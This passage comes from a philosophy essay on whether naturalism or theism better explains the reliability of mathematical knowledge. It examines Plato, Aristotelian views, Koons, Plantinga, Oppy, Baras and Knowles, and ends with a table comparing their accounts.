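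An opponent of naturalism can answer that mathematical facts could at least help explain what a soul believes. Perhaps physical causes fully explain what a brain does but not what a soul does. Even if this is right about brains, it doesn't tell us how a soul's beliefs are connected to mathematical facts. Koons suggests that people may have direct contact with these facts, with no causal process in between. He thinks naturalists can't say this, because for them any such contact has to go through a physical process. But Chudnoff describes much the same kind of direct, non-causal connection, and he thinks people have it without any supernatural abilities.

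The ability to do arithmetic depends heavily on the brain. A stroke in the parietal lobe can leave an otherwise articulate person unable to do simple subtraction. A dualist can say that the soul uses the brain as an instrument, but then the brain seems to account for much of what the soul was meant to explain.

Plato thought our souls learned mathematics before we were born. In the *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are 2 feet long, so its area must be 8 square feet. The boy first suggests sides of 4 feet, which would give 16, and then 3 feet, which would give 9. After more questions he sees that a square drawn on the diagonal of the original has the right area. Nobody has taught him geometry, so Socrates concludes that he is remembering what his soul already knew.

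This moves the learning earlier without explaining it. If the soul had to meet the Forms to know them, they presumably had some effect on it. Baras (2017), in *A reliability challenge to theistic Platonism*, remarks that perceiving them seems like a causal activity. If the soul could know the Forms without being affected by them, it is unclear why it had to meet them. The boy also has a diagram and a teacher who asks leading questions, and these may be enough to explain his success.

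In the *Phaedo*, Plato adds that the soul resembles the Forms, since both are invisible and neither falls apart as bodies do. But two things can resemble each other without having any contact. Souls also differ from numbers in the most relevant respect, since a soul changes when it learns something and numbers never change.

### An intellect that takes in universals

Aristotle's followers have a better answer, because they place shapes and quantities in physical things, which affect our senses. On their view, the intellect then takes in the shape without the matter. Aristotle compared perception to wax, which takes the imprint of a gold ring without the gold.

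Followers of Thomas Aquinas, such as Feser, argue that only an immaterial intellect could grasp a universal. A triangle drawn on paper has sides of some definite length, but a person can think about triangles in general without thinking of any particular length. If that thought were physical, they say, it would be a particular thing, like the drawing.

A thought needn't have the features of what it is about, though, any more than the word "triangle" needs three sides. Physicalists must explain how a brain state can be about *all* triangles, but that is the problem of definite thoughts again, and it arises for false beliefs as well as true ones. On the Aristotelian view, our beliefs about triangles tend to be right because triangular things affect our eyes, and a physicalist can say the same. The view even makes the isolation premise less plausible, since nothing cuts off a physical mind from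 the shapes of physical things. It also has the same trouble with huge infinite sets as before.

Koons's explanation is that God made us, and he doesn't rest his case on souls. He thinks someone who believes in souls but not in God has to explain either how a lot of uncoordinated souls could produce an orderly world or how they got into a physical world that was already there. We could add that nothing about being a soul explains why it should be good at arithmetic.

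### God as the designer of our minds

Koons offers three arguments, each of which depends on the earlier ones succeeding at least in part. He begins by asking what best explains the reliability of our intuitions. Christians believe that God made human beings in his image, so they can expect our minds to tend towards the truth, at least when we think without hurry or distraction. Naturalists have to rely on natural selection, which favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. One of his examples is mathematical induction, the rule that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then all natural numbers have it. People don't need this rule for practical tasks such as counting the lions in a clearing.

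He adds that natural selection tends to produce quick, approximate methods, which aren't good enough for knowledge. One engineer might use an approximation that gives the right answer 80% of the time, while another uses an exact method but makes slips 25% of the time. The second engineer knows the answer 75% of the time, while the first never knows it, even though she is right more often. This is a good point about the abilities that natural selection gave us directly, but people learned long division from each other, and it is an exact method in which they make slips.

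A naturalist might try to avoid the problem by becoming a fictionalist about arithmetic. Koons replies that fictionalists still need to believe that arithmetic is consistent, and that this belief is itself about numbers. Gödel showed how to give every formula and proof a code number, which turns "no proof leads from the axioms to 0 = 1" into a statement of arithmetic. Field can answer that consistency is a fact about what follows from what, and that the arithmetical statement only encodes it, but he would still have to explain how we know that fact.

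Koons then argues deductively that intuitive knowledge requires a real connection with the facts, and that naturalists can't provide one. To support this, he imagines that aliens interfere with evolution on a million planets and give each intelligent species different intuitions. One species ends up with true ones by chance. Koons thinks its members still lack knowledge, even if they could not have belonged to that species without those intuitions. This larger version of the pill example is a problem for anyone who thinks that evolution alone gave us the axioms, but it doesn't count against what people learn by trying things out and finding contradictions.

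Koons aims his last argument at readers whom the others have only half convinced. He argues that if naturalism were true, there would be a serious possibility that our intuitions are unreliable, and this would undermine all of them, as the truth about the pill undermined the hotel guest's belief. But we do have intuitive knowledge, so he concludes that nothing has undermined it and that naturalism is false.

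For this to work, the doubt would have to be very strong, since people can trust a faculty before anyone can explain how it works, as we saw with eyesight. Unlike the hotel guest, who had learned something definite and damaging about the source of her belief, a naturalist who hasn't yet explained intuition has not learned anything that counts against it.

Mistakes are also a problem for Koons's explanation. If God made us to reach the truth through unhurried thought, it is surprising that Frege based his work on a false principle about sets after years of such thought. Leon (2019), in *A Priori (Atheism)*, makes a similar point about our knowledge of what is possible. We are good at judging possibilities close to ordinary experience, but people keep disagreeing about remote ones, such as whether there could be disembodied souls. Leon thinks we should expect this if we work out what is possible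 from what we know about the actual world, but not if God gave us a special insight. Set theorists' uncertainty about the continuum hypothesis fits this pattern. A theist can say that God had no reason to tell us whether the hypothesis is true, but then it is hard to say what the theistic explanation predicts.

In "Evidence for God from Certainty" (2008), as summarised on PhilArchive, the philosopher Katherin Rogers considers beliefs such as 2 + 2 = 4, which are true, which we can't doubt, and which feel different from other beliefs. She argues that if mathematical objects are abstract, naturalists can't explain such beliefs causally, because they can't show how anything inert could be part of a chain of physical causes. She also rejects theories that say the beliefs merely correspond to abstract objects. According to Baras, she concludes that our knowledge of facts like 2 + 2 = 4 supports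 theism. But something inert can't be part of a chain of supernatural causes either, so Rogers must explain God's knowledge of numbers in some other way.

### Numbers as God's thoughts

One response is to deny that numbers are independent of God. Plantinga (2007) sketches this idea in *Two Dozen (or so) Theistic Arguments*, his notes for a 1986 lecture, which he warns only point towards good arguments. He observes that students always seem to think of numbers as ideas. There are far too many numbers for them all to be human ideas, so perhaps they are God's ideas.

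Plantinga says something similar about sets. Cantor described a set as a collection of objects of our intuition or thought into a whole, which suggests that someone has to do the collecting. This would explain why no set is a member of itself, since the members must exist before anyone can collect them. But no human being has ever thought of the members of most sets together, so Plantinga suggests that an infinite mind collects them.

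If Plantinga is right that numbers are God's thoughts, Benacerraf's problem seems to disappear. God is causally related both to those thoughts and to us, so we can be causally related to numbers through God. Plantinga adds that if numbers were "just there" and had no causal relations, it would be hard to see how even God could know about them.

However, being causally related to a thinker isn't enough for knowing what she thinks. A boy is causally related to his mother in many ways and may have no idea that she is thinking about her tax return. God presumably has thoughts about the continuum hypothesis too, but we don't know whether it is true, even if God created us. If God explains how the child knows that 641 is prime, it must be by having given her a mind that can work it out. So Plantinga's suggestion about numbers depends on the idea that God designed our minds.

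Graham Oppy argues in *Abstract Objects* that "God's ideas" could mean either particular events in God's mind or what God is thinking. When two children think about 7, there are two mental events but only one number, so Oppy considers it a mistake to identify a number with an event in anyone's mind. If 7 is instead what the children are thinking about, calling it an idea doesn't tell us what it is, because that is the abstract object we were asking about. *A Challenge to Divine Psychologism* similarly objects that Plantinga's view identifies a thing with God's relation to that thing. If God's thinking about 7 relates God to 7, it is odd to say that 7 is that thinking.

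Oppy also doubts that infinitely many numbers require an infinite mind. One person can think that every number has a successor, and infinitely many further claims follow from that single thought. This seems a fair reply to the point about how many numbers there are, but it would be hard to reconcile with the view that 641 was prime before people existed.

The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig objects that if propositions were God's thoughts, they would be private and nobody could communicate them. Welty (2019), in *Do Divine Conceptualist Accounts Fail?*, defends the view against this and other criticisms. A natural defence is that we can think *what* God thinks without sharing God's act of thinking, but that reintroduces Oppy's distinction. Menzel, in *The Argument from Collections*, looks for the most plausible version of Plantinga's argument about sets. He concludes that it doesn't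 at first seem to explain more than a belief in sets without God would, but then argues that theists can avoid a dilemma that other believers in sets face.

Divine conceptualism replaces abstract objects with God's thoughts, as Reasonable Faith's *Absolute Creationism and Divine Conceptualism* explains. An opponent of naturalism who adopts this view can therefore no longer defend the isolation premise by saying that numbers are abstract and cause nothing.

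### How God knows mathematics

Leon says that a theist has to explain both how God knows mathematics and how God ensures that people know it. Baras argues that theistic platonists, who believe in God and also in numbers that don't depend on God, can't do this. On their view, God's beliefs match the mathematical facts, but God didn't make those facts true and they had no effect on God. If this independence is a reason to think that nobody can explain our reliability about mathematics, it is an equally good reason to think the same about God's.

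Nearly every explanation leaves something else to explain, and that alone is usually no objection to it. We can explain why thirty pupils know that 641 is prime by saying that their teacher told them, even if we have no idea how she found out. But if we brought in the teacher only because we thought nobody could just happen to be right about numbers, we can't then say that she just happens to be right.

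Rogers suggested to Baras that we shouldn't expect to explain God's beliefs, because we can't study God. Baras answers that his reasoning relied on the beliefs and the facts being independent, not on a lack of evidence, and that this independence holds for God's beliefs as much as for ours.

Joshua Thurow suggested that God necessarily knows everything, and that necessary facts may not need explaining. Baras replies that we seem able to conceive of a world without God, which is some reason to think such a world is possible. He also thinks that necessary truths can call for explanation. If we knew only that Goldbach's conjecture held for even numbers up to 100, he suggests, we would have reason to think that it was either false or explainable. The sixteen calculator numbers are a clearer example, because we found out why 37 divides them all.

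A referee suggested that numbers might act on God but not directly on the natural world. Baras concedes that this solves the problem for anyone who can believe it. He can't, because what made it hard to believe that numbers act on nature makes it equally hard to believe that they act on God.

Baras's challenge doesn't apply if mathematical facts depend on God. Koons suggests that the fact that 641 is prime might be part of God's awareness, in which case God can't be wrong about it. But then God can't think that 641 is prime *because* it is, since God's thinking is what makes it so. A theist can say that God's nature allows no alternative, though that fact about God's nature is no easier to explain than the axioms of arithmetic.

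### Knowles's theory of divine knowledge

In *The uncanny accuracy of God's mathematical beliefs*, Knowles (2019) defends theistic platonists against Baras by developing a general theory of God's knowledge. He assumes that God's knowledge is the same basic kind as ours, since otherwise we couldn't use it to explain anything, and that it is the best possible knowledge of that kind.

Part of the theory concerns acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing rather than of a representation of it. A person in pain is aware of the pain itself. If a mural has three spots, you can just see that there are three. If it has 1,242, you may have to rely on the artist to tell you the number, but God would see that there were 1,242 as easily as you see three.

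Knowles also relies on understanding, which he takes to be a grasp of how things depend on each other. A new firefighter may correctly conclude that faulty wiring burned down a house. An expert on combustion understands more, because she can also tell how the fire would have developed with less oxygen or different insulation.

On this theory, God knows something if and only if God is acquainted with three things: God's own belief in it, God's understanding of the fact, and whatever in that understanding explains why the belief is true. This allows God to know about things that God can't be acquainted with. If only the present exists, for example, God can't be acquainted with the sunrise of 19 February 2060. But God can be acquainted with the masses and laws of motion that will bring it about, and these explain why God's belief about the sunrise is true.

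Knowles thinks God can't be acquainted with numbers, because they would have to act on God's mind in something like the way causes do. So God must know them in another way. The platonists Knowles has in mind hold that mathematical facts help explain physical ones, as in the example of the 23 strawberries. God understands the physical world perfectly, and so understands how mathematical facts help explain it.

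God also organises this mathematics under the best axioms, which, as in human mathematics, must balance being obvious against being fruitful. It is obvious that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, but less obvious that if some number is at least as large as every member of a non-empty set of real numbers, there is a smallest such number. Mathematicians accept the second as an axiom because it rules out gaps between the real numbers and lets them prove a great deal.

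God then sees at once everything that follows from the axioms, which human beings often fail to do. For example, (1 + 1/*n*)ⁿ approaches *e*, which is about 2.718, as *n* grows. It is 2 when *n* is 1, about 2.594 when *n* is 10 and about 2.705 when *n* is 100. People can easily think that it approaches 1, because 1 + 1/*n* approaches 1, and 1 multiplied by itself is always 1.

God's mathematical beliefs therefore rest on an inference from physical facts to the mathematics that best explains them. Such inferences can go wrong, so Knowles has to explain why God's never do. He answers that God is a perfect knower, and explains this by imagining independent witnesses, each more likely to assert something if it is true than if it is false. The more of them agree, the closer we get to certainty. For example, suppose each witness is right 60% of the time and we start out undecided. If ten agree,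 the probability that they are right is about 98%, and if twenty agree, it is about 99.97%. God is more reliable than any number of such witnesses. Knowles concludes that God's perfection explains why God's mathematical beliefs are true, and that God made sure our own inferences wouldn't mislead us.

This is much more informative than saying that God knows everything, but the witnesses don't show why God can't be wrong. We can rely on witnesses only because what they assert depends to some extent on the truth. If a thousand witnesses had opinions about 641 that had nothing to do with 641, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that they were right. Baras wanted to know how anyone's beliefs about numbers could depend on the truth if numbers are independent and inert.

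Knowles can reply that God's beliefs do depend on the mathematical facts, through the physical facts that mathematics helps explain. But then this dependence provides most of the explanation, and a naturalist can appeal to it too.

### Whether a naturalist can borrow this answer

Human beings are also aware of physical facts. If mathematical facts help explain why the mother can't share her strawberries equally, people can infer the mathematics from what they observe, and the mathematical facts are then part of why they believe it. Knowles doubts that this is enough without God, because our judgements about which explanation is best may reflect our own limitations more than the world. He says naturalists need to find something about these judgements that explains why they are true.

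Naturalists can point out that we can check how well such judgements do elsewhere. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there was another planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of where he had predicted. He later proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. People can correct such mistakes by looking at the sky. They can't look at numbers, so naturalists have to assume that a method which often works for planets also works for numbers. Even then, the method would fall well short of God's infallibility, but Field only asked why mathematicians are *mostly* right.

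So a naturalist can borrow everything in Knowles's account except the guarantee that the judgements are right, and Knowles doesn't fully explain that guarantee even in God's case. Some opponents of naturalism accept the isolation premise because they think mathematical facts explain nothing physical. His account won't help them, because he assumes that mathematical facts do explain some physical things.

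In *How does God know that 2 + 2 = 4?*, Andrew Brenner suggests instead that mathematical facts ground God's beliefs, so that God believes that 2 + 2 = 4 in virtue of the fact that it is. This would connect God with numbers without any causes. Naturalists can't simply apply the same account to people, because a child's beliefs depend on what happens in her head and are sometimes false. But if a fact about inert objects can ground God's belief, the objects' inertness alone doesn't show that such a fact can't help explain a child's belief.

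### The rivals compared

| View | What explains the match between beliefs and facts? | What does it leave unexplained? | What does it assume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalism, with learning and proof | People try things out, follow proofs and give up what leads to contradictions | How we know which very large sets exist | Facts about what follows from what can help explain what a brain does |
| Plato's souls | Souls met the Forms before birth | How they met them, and why they saw them correctly | Souls exist before bodies |
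| An Aristotelian intellect | The intellect takes in shapes and quantities from things we perceive | How we know about structures that no physical thing has | Universals exist in things, and only an immaterial mind can grasp them |
| God as designer (Koons) | God made our minds to reach the truth | How God knows, and why some intuitions are false | God exists and wants us to know mathematics |
| Numbers as God's thoughts (Plantinga) | God knows God's own thoughts and gave us minds that can follow them | How a number can be a thought, and why God has these thoughts | God exists, and numbers depend on God |
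| God's perfect inferences (Knowles) | God's judgements can't be wrong, and God made ours accurate | Why God's judgements can't be wrong | God exists, and independent mathematical facts help explain physical ones |

Theists seem to have their strongest case in the mathematics furthest from experience. A God who knew all about infinite sets could have given us true intuitions about them, whereas a naturalist may have to be agnostic about many of the axioms. But this is an advantage only if our beliefs about such sets are true, and a naturalist who isn't sure of that doesn't yet have a match between beliefs and facts to explain.

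None of the explanations that rely on God requires *people* to have immaterial minds. If engineers can build a calculator that divides correctly, God could presumably make a purely physical brain that does too. If God made it that way because of what is true in arithmetic, the fact that 641 is prime would help explain what the brain's owner believes, and the isolation premise as it stands would be false.

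A theist could replace it with the premise that mathematical facts can't affect a purely physical mind unless God connects them. The revised argument can still count against naturalism, but it gives no reason to think that the mind is immaterial. To defend the new premise, the theist would have to show that nothing in nature, including calculation and proof, could make the connection without God.
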